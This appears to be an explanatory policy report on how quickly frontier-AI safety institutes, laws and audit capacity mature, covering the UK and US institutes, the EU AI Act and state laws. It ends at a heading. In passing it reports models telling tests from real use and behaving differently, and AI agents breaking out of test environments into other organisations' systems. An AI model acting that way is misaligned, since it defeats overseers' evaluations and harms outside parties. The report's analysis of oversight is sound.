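# How Quickly Institutions, Laws and Standards for Frontier AI Are Maturing

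## What does it mean for a safety institution to mature?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A single general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) uses a definition that requires a frontier model to match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models, so a model drops out of the category when better ones appear.

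Governments single out frontier AI models because the models might help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks or spread disinformation on a large scale, and because people might lose control of them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on advisers from more than 30 countries, finds that criminals already use AI for fraud and hacking. The case for the gravest dangers still rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Since the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments have been responding by setting up safety institutes, writing laws, developing technical standards and building the capacity to audit.

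### From law to auditor

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate anyone. The American one began the day after President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI, and Caputo wrote in early 2025 that it had mostly run evaluations in partnership with AI companies. Laws put duties on developers. A technical standard, agreed and published by a recognised body, specifies how to meet a requirement or test for it. In the European Union, some of these are harmonised standards. Once the EU cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation examines a developer's models or safety practices. Audit capacity is the supply of people competent to do this and the access they need.

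These four depend on one another. Legislators write a duty into law, a standards body works out how companies can meet it, an auditor checks whether a company has, and a public authority penalises the company if it hasn't. Safety institutes are separate from these four and supply much of the science, especially the tests.

The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer of such a model must evaluate the risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate evaluation, so the European Commission's AI Office started work on a code of practice to stand in until formal standards exist. Under the code, companies write down how they will investigate and reduce their models' risks. These written plans give an outside auditor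 something definite to check and the AI Office something definite to enforce.

If any one part is missing, the others lose much of their use. Without a standard, neither a company nor a court can know when the company has done enough. Without auditors, the authority has to take the company's word. Without an authority, nobody has to act on an auditor's findings. This last weakness showed in 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers into the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report, calling it proprietary. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), legal requirements for independent audits are only slowly taking shape, and companies still decide what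 access groups like METR get.

### Five stages and three lags

An institution matures as it moves from being founded to measurably reducing the harm it exists to prevent. We can divide this process into five stages.

1. Founded: the body exists and has a mandate.
2. Given legal authority: somebody has a binding duty, and the body, or another one working with it, can act on a breach.
3. Staffed and equipped: it has the people, tools and access that the work calls for.
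4. In routine use: companies and officials go through its procedures as a matter of course, including when nobody is watching.
5. Shown to reduce harm: the harm has fallen, and there is reason to credit the institution with some of the fall.

An institution can reach these stages out of order. A safety institute may be well staffed for years and never acquire legal authority. An institution can also go backwards, as American policy did when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in 2025.

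Three lags separate the recognition of a hazard from a measurable fall in harm. The enactment lag lasts from when the hazard is recognized until a binding rule passes. The implementation lag lasts from then until the rule's duties are enforced, and most of the hiring, standard-writing and auditor training has to happen during it. The effectiveness lag lasts from the start of enforcement until harm measurably falls. People who ask how long regulation takes often mean only one of these, usually the enactment lag.

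### Seat belts

Car seat belts in the United States went through all five stages. According to a history from Columbus Air Force Base, the Colorado State Medical Society supported fitting lap belts in every vehicle in 1953, and the Society of Automotive Engineers appointed its first seat belt committee in 1955. About 1 percent of American drivers used belts at the time. A Volvo engineer introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. ABC 17 News reports that Wisconsin became the first state to require belts in 1961, and that the federal requirement for new cars followed in 1968. If the doctors' call marks the recognition of the hazard, the enactment lag was 15 years. The lag was arguably longer, since people had already been dying in car crashes for half a century.

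Judged only by its rules, seat belt regulation was complete in 1968, but very little had changed on the road. When carmakers fitted interlocks, which kept a car from starting until the occupants had buckled up, the public objected and Congress moved quickly to limit them. Belt use was then only 11 to 14 percent, according to Marist Poll, despite a mandate, a standard and a belt in nearly every new car.

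The next step was to require occupants to wear seat belts. *New York State Imposes the First Mandatory Seat-Belt Law* (Archer, 2023) dates the law to 12 July 1984. Marist Poll says it took effect on 1 December of that year, while AAA Northeast, the motorists' association, gives 1 January 1985. A period of warnings before the 50-dollar fines began might explain the difference. Either way, the law took effect in under six months. In 1985, a study for the carmakers found that 86 percent of Americans believed belts saved lives but 41 percent wore them. By 2021, use exceeded 90 percent.

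Seat belts prevent more deaths when more people wear them. EBSCO, a reference publisher, cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the estimate that wearing a belt can cut crash deaths by 45 percent. At 14 percent use, belts would prevent about 6 percent of the deaths that would otherwise occur. At 92 percent, AAA Northeast's figure for today, they would prevent about 41 percent. This rough calculation assumes that people who buckle up crash as often and as badly as people who don't. Belts protect their wearers equally well in both cases, so the difference comes from the fourth stage, routine use, which took decades.

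How long seat belt rules took to work depends on which rule we count from. If we count from 1968, most of the benefit was still missing 16 years later. If we count from New York's law, the gain looks much quicker, but ABC 17 News attributes the change to public education and enforcement as well as laws. Enforcement also varied, since police in some states can stop a car for a belt violation alone, while in others they need a second offence. Any figure for how long an institution needed should come with its start and end points.

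### Why activity is a poor measure of effect

Founding dates, budgets and pages of rules are the easiest things to find out about an institution, and they are available from the first day, but they measure activity rather than success. A budget can grow because the institution works well or because the problem has got worse, and a long rulebook may mean thorough oversight or an industry that has learned to fill in forms. These figures are still worth recording as conditions of later success, since an institution with no staff will not reduce any risk.

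In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. But Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice as limited, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to tell how well current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies follow them.

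Evidence on seat belts came in every year because crashes are common. AAA Northeast cites a federal estimate that seat belts save roughly 15,000 lives annually. Now suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a good institution halves this to 0.5 percent. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 90 percent without the institution and 95 percent with it. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence of whether the institution works, even though halving the risk would be an enormous achievement. It would take about 600 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour a working institution over a useless one by twenty to one.

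Regulators of rare disasters therefore look for earlier signs, such as near misses, minor incidents, failed inspections and test results. These signs are also unreliable for AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens afterwards, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and behave differently. Some AI harms, such as fraud and fake intimate images, happen every day. An institution that dealt with those could in principle reach the fifth stage, much as seat belts did, but it would need systematic data on how common they are, and such data remain scarce.

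Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

### Why speed matters

The dilemma is harder because the technology keeps advancing. METR tracks this progress with the 50 percent time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The time horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, though people often misread it as how long the AI can keep working.

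METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent and faster doubling time of four months. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as improving significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology may have changed by the time the rules apply.

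The mismatch between lawmaking and AI progress can become large. Suppose a law takes three years from proposal to enforcement, and models can manage one-hour tasks when it is proposed. If the length of task they can manage doubles every seven months, they will manage tasks of about 35 hours, or most of a working week, by the time enforcement starts. If it doubles every four months, they will manage tasks of 512 hours, or around three months of full-time work. Both figures assume that the trend holds, which it may not.

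A law can also become outdated because progress changes direction. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a similar one of 10²⁶ in the revoked American order, were based on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger training runs. Caputo warned in early 2025 that companies were already getting gains by letting models compute for longer while answering, and that training thresholds might miss this. The EU law obliges the Commission to keep its coverage up to date, but updates also take time.

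There are reasons to doubt the steepest estimates of AI progress. The tasks in METR's suite have answers that a computer can check, and as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Naam uses figures from inside the companies to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the charts badly overstate what AI manages in real work and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. METR's newer, more open-ended tests also give reason for doubt, since its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of those tests, adds that the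 abilities are getting harder to measure.

These doubts do not remove the mismatch, however. Even the sceptics' preferred measure, OpenAI's 46 percent, has doubled from 23 percent in March, and few legislatures finish a major law in seven months. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the pace may itself be rising. METR's best guess is that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, though the redactions mean outsiders have to take much of this estimate on trust. Rodriguez concludes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI) that each shorter cycle leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next.

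A common argument for slowing AI down depends partly on how quickly institutions mature. Some people would give up a lot for an extra year before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on something like the scale of the industrial revolution, partly because they hope institutions will improve in that time. Anyone who reasons this way has to assume some rate of improvement, even if they don't state it.

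There are competing views of how quickly institutions mature. One view is that they improve steadily as staff gain experience, standards bodies finish drafts, and auditors learn what to look for, so each year brings about as much progress as the last. Another view, which political scientists call punctuated equilibrium, is that policy hardly moves for long periods and then changes abruptly, often after a disaster puts the subject on the agenda. In that case, most extra years would add very little and a few would add a great deal.

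## How fast have government AI safety institutes grown?

AI safety institutes have a longer record than most other institutions built for frontier AI. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and six more countries and the EU had set up comparable bodies by February 2025. An institute can start work without a new law, though it needs money, a host organisation, researchers, and companies willing to give them access. Institutes therefore give a fair idea of how fast governments can move when they face few obstacles.

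### The British institute

The British institute began as a taskforce, initially called the Foundation Model Taskforce, to which the government committed £100 million in April 2023. In June the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. The taskforce hired researchers from AI companies and universities. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, the government turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute published its first test results, covering five models it did not name, in May 2024, thirteen months after the government committed the money.

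In November 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published an evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, by its own count. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with their latest models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This is good evidence that companies now use the British institute routinely, but weaker evidence that it is more skilled than the American one, because companies choose what to put in these documents.

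The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on crime, cyber attacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Much of the testing continued as before, because the institute's first results had already covered cyber and chemical risks.

The UK institute's funding has grown. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, which makes it the best-funded agency of its kind. In October 2026, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million. The Budget that included this money also paid for new bodies alongside the institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists among them a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents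 in which AI agents go rogue. Ministers could have given that job to the institute, but they seem to want it to remain a body that tests and advises.

The British institute has no regulatory powers of its own and could not compel a company to hand over a model. It does have influence, which Transformer attributes to people and partnerships. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. On the five-stage scale, the institute has staff and equipment (stage 3) and is largely in routine use (stage 4), but it skipped legal authority (stage 2).

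### Three names in Washington

The American institute started inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, it got its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024 and an initial budget of $10 million in March, and its consortium had more than 280 organisations by December. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release.

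In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its work on testing, and the department told it to examine foreign models and represent the United States abroad.

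Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026. CAISI then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

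The events of 2026 did more damage than the renamings. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. He still held both jobs in November.

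The centre also lost some control over what it could tell the public. It had just reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as covering tests before and after release. In May, White House officials had the centre take down its announcement of the agreements. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI testing. The centre continued to evaluate models internally.

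Despite the halt, on 17 July NIST published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general abilities matched those of an American model released about six months earlier, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber attacks. CAISI finished the work 22 days after the model came out, so the centre clearly still had its technical ability. In late November this was still the only model assessment on the centre's page. It covers a foreign model that was already available, but the centre was set up to inform decisions that mostly concern American models about to be released.

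CAISI has also published guidance under its new name. A NIST list of recent work includes practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a joint exercise with the British institute. So the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) slightly overstated the case when it said on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

The same article, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The reported request is consistent with earlier White House decisions about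 who could lead the centre and what it could publish.

### Is British funding six times the American figure, or eight?

In July 2026 Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, and its staff at more than three times. In November the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Most of the difference between the two funding ratios comes from what each outlet counted on the American side, rather than from a widening gap.

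Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the 2026 total at $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress.

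Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, Mint's figure of £66 million a year is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million. The first ratio matches Transformer's "almost six". The second is somewhat above the Associated Press's eight, possibly because the Associated Press used a slightly lower British figure. For example, £240 million spread evenly over four years is £60 million a year, almost exactly eight times the $10 million American budget.

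Neither comparison includes the new £120 million, which equals about 16 years of the American centre's regular budget. That budget has not increased in three years, so it has shrunk after inflation.

### The bills

No statute establishes the American centre. Its work rests entirely on executive branch decisions, which the executive branch can undo. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill that would write the centre into law.

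The House science committee unanimously approved the measure in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend, so appropriators would still have to provide the money. The full six years would total $120 million, less than the extra sum Britain announced in a single Budget.

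Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. A procedural rule may also have played a part. Transformer reports that committees cannot exceed a ceiling set by House appropriators, which was $20 million.

More money for the centre has support in both parties and in the White House. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", and that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger centre. With so little open opposition, the flat budget is more likely due to priorities and procedure than to anyone wanting the centre to fail.

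Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. As of July, the two had not introduced the full bill, and it had lost most Democratic support over a clause that would override state AI laws.

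### Other countries and the EU

The EU promised its AI Office legal powers before the office had many of its staff, whereas the British institute hired staff without ever getting such powers. The European Commission set up the office in early 2024, mainly as an enforcer. Under the EU AI Act, it is due to gain powers in August 2026 to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines.

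Most of the other institutes are smaller. Several governments gave the title to an existing research centre or linked existing universities. Such an institute can exist from the day a minister announces it, so its founding date reveals little about how long the work took. Japan AISI's publications include an incident response guide explaining to managers and security teams why they should prepare for AI failures. Guidance like this is useful, but much easier to produce than a test of an unreleased model.

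The table gives each body's stage, from 1 (founded) to 5 (shown to reduce harm). For every body except the British and American ones, the staff and budget entries are from launch and the stages are rough judgements.

| Body | Founded | Staff | Budget | Legal powers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nov 2023 (taskforce from Apr 2023) | More than three times the US centre's | About £66m a year, plus £120m announced in Oct 2026 | None | 3 and largely 4, without 2 |
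| US CAISSI | Nov 2023 | Less than a third of the UK's | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan over two years | None | 3 in part; 4 in part, now slipping |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | About 140 planned | From the Commission's budget | Information requests, evaluations and fines under the AI Act | 2, moving into 3 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Feb 2024 | Small team in a government IT agency | Through its host | None | 1, partly 3 |
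| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Researchers at an existing university centre | S$50m for that centre, from 2022 | None | 1, partly 3 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Nov 2024 | Draws on existing research bodies | C$50m over five years | None | 1, partly 3 |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Nov 2024 | About 30 planned | Through a state research institute | None itself; a ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | 2, through the ministry |
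| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Jan 2025 | Network of universities and partners | Part of the national AI programme | None | 1 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Feb 2025 | Network of existing institutions | Through its members | None | 1 |

None of the institutes has reached stage 5. Nobody has shown that AI causes less harm because one of them exists, and even the British institute, which has the best case, would struggle to prove it. When a company fixes a vulnerability that the institute found, the fix probably prevents some attacks, but no one can observe them.

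Governments have also linked their institutes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate, and an international network of institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, which has the strongest AI developers outside America, was not among them. Members run joint tests and compare methods, which helps small institutes learn from large ones. The network cannot require anything of its members or of companies. NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, so the network, like the British and American institutes, has dropped the word "safety" from its name.

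### Can a government build an institute in a year?

Britain and the United States built technical skill quickly. Britain took thirteen months to go from funding to published tests. The American institute took about twelve to go from its announcement to a published evaluation of a model it had tested before release. Both had unusual help. Britain had £100 million at the start and a prime minister who wanted a summit to succeed, NIST already employed measurement specialists, and the leading companies cooperated. Countries with fewer AI researchers and no frontier developers of their own probably can't count on the same speed.

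In the two years after the first, Britain kept adding money to its institute, while the American centre's regular budget stayed where it began. An institute's early growth is therefore a poor guide to its size three years later.

The institutes' authority has grown much more slowly. After three years, neither the British nor the American institute can require a company to submit a model. The American testing framework of 2026 asks companies to volunteer their models up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other partners. In August five Democratic senators asked for a framework in law, and MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that the administration had not disclosed the contents of the existing one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later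 refused to release key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

The administration's treatment of two Anthropic models in mid-2026 shows that technical skill has little influence without authority. The administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, formally made the decision. CAISI appears to have tested at least one of the models days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Yet Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence, and that a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders determined the outcome. The government had competent testers, but no rule required anyone to consider their findings.

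The American record also shows that an institute can go backwards. The centre first lost its independence, when the White House took control of appointments and publication. It continued its technical work, including the GLM-5.2 assessment, but the Associated Press reports that staff have left. Researchers who can't publish and don't know who will lead them next month have good reasons to go elsewhere, and the centre could lose its team much faster than the year it took to assemble it.

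Writing the centre into law would stop a president from abolishing it by order, and a stable mandate might make recruitment easier. It would not settle who runs the centre, however. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director by statute in 2021, but that office also lost its director and came under an acting head in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. The acting head, Jay Clayton, was already director of national intelligence and chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. H.R. 9363, as the committee approved it, would not give the centre much more to work with either. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill the centre could do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better".

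## How long do frontier-AI laws take to come into force?

The British and American institutes can test a model only if its developer hands it over, and only a law can compel developers to do so. Since 2023 several governments have passed laws that put duties directly on developers, but none of these laws took full effect on the day it passed. Typically the first duties take effect some months later, an authority then gains the power to penalise breaches, and it uses that power later still.

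The table shows the number of calendar months from each proposal to each later step, so a figure can be off by a few weeks. A dash marks a step that has not happened or has no reliable date.

| Law | Proposed | Passed | First main duties on developers | Power to penalise | First known use of powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | 39 (Jul 2024) | 52 (Aug 2025) | 64 (Aug 2026) | 64 (requests for information, Aug 2026) |
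| California SB 1047 | Feb 2024 | 6 (Aug 2024), vetoed a month later | — | — | — |
| California SB 53 | Jan 2025 | 8 (Sep 2025) | 12 (Jan 2026) | 12 (Jan 2026) | — |
| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | 9 (signed Dec 2025) | 22 (Jan 2027) | 22 (Jan 2027) | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | — | — | Audits from 2028 | — | — |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | May 2024 | 7 (Dec 2024) | 20 (Jan 2026) | 32 at the earliest (Jan 2027) | — |
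| China, generative AI measures | Apr 2023 | 3 (Jul 2023) | 4 (Aug 2023) | 4 (Aug 2023) | 4 (first approvals, Aug 2023) |
| US Great American AI Act | Jun 2026, as a draft | — | — | — | — |
| US FRONTIER Act | Jul 2026 | — | — | — | — |

The time from passing a law to being able to penalise violations was 25 months in the EU and will be at least as long in South Korea. New York allowed 13 months, California four and China one.

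### The EU's 64 months

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, 39 months later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates that followed. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. Duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, 52 months after the proposal, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. The Commission can now also restrict access to models, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

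During the 25 months between publication and enforcement, the length of tasks that models can complete grew about twelvefold if it doubled every seven months, or about 76-fold if it doubled every four months.

For frontier AI, the 64-month figure overstates the delay. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, and the Parliament and the member states added the chapter during the negotiations. Counting from June 2023, when the Parliament adopted its version, the EU needed 13 months to publish the rules, 26 to make them binding and 38 to be able to enforce them. Adding the chapter to a bill already under negotiation saved time, but it also tied the model rules to long arguments about police cameras and hiring software.

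The 64-month figure understates the wait for models that were on the market before August 2025. Commission guidance, which Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, gives developers until August 2027 to bring those models into full compliance, 76 months after the law was proposed.

The EU also amended parts of the Act before they applied. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to take effect. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

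### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Two lawyers, Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, date them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

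The Office sent two sets of requests. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office about compliance.

Lawyers could dispute how binding these requests were. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request under the rules for some other AI systems, though it risks a fine if it replies misleadingly. But requests to developers of general-purpose models fall under Article 91, and Mondaq holds that ignoring one of those can bring the full 3 percent fine. If so, the requests were binding despite their title. The companies answered,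 so this reading has not been tested.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon about the questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. Her staff were still analysing the replies to the first requests. She said the Commission always starts with requests and may open formal investigations later.

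No public report up to early December 2026 mentions a fine, a corrective order or a restriction on any model. The EU has so far used only the mildest of its enforcement powers, which is not surprising after four months and doesn't mean the others are useless. Some of the bodies around the AI Office are also still new. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives, elected its chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November.

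The incidents have also exposed a gap that may take much longer to close. The agents escaped during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but holds that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the Commission fines a company on that basis, the company can appeal, and the EU's courts will have to settle a question that legislators left open in 2024. Such appeals often take years.

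### The American states

California's first attempt at a frontier-AI law never came into force. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

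Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener tried again with SB 53, which he introduced in January 2025. He added the main safety duties in July, after the academics recommended more transparency. Newsom signed the bill in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

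How long California took depends on where the count begins. SB 53's duties took effect 23 months after Wiener first proposed SB 1047, 12 months after SB 53 was introduced, and six months after its main safety provisions appeared in the text. The 23-month figure best reflects the political effort, because much of the work on SB 53 happened during the fight over SB 1047.

The main duties of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act begin on 1 January 2027, 22 months after legislators introduced it in March 2025. They passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with provisions close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

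Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits, a requirement that California gave up, but only from 2028. Even if legislators first proposed the audits in early 2026, developers will have had about two years to prepare. The delay gives auditors time to train staff and companies time to keep the records an audit needs. It also means that developers will release several more generations of models before the hardest duty in any of these state laws takes effect.

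### South Korea and China

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the first of the 19 bills merged into it was introduced. Earlier versions had spent years in the previous Assembly and lapsed when its term ended. The Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce risks, and sets broader rules on high-impact uses and labelling. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The fines therefore give large companies no financial incentive to comply before 2027, and little after that.

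China moved fastest. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July, and they took effect in August. Companies that offer generative AI to the public are responsible for what their models produce. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of August, regulators had cleared the first chatbots, including Baidu's, for general release.

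China's measures show that a strong state can have binding rules on AI within four months, but the rules address a different hazard from the one that most safety institutes study. A regulator issued them together with other government departments, so no legislature had to debate them. Their main purpose is to control content, and they exempt AI that a developer keeps in-house, which would leave out most of the testing in which Western models escaped in 2026.

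### Congress and the fight over state laws

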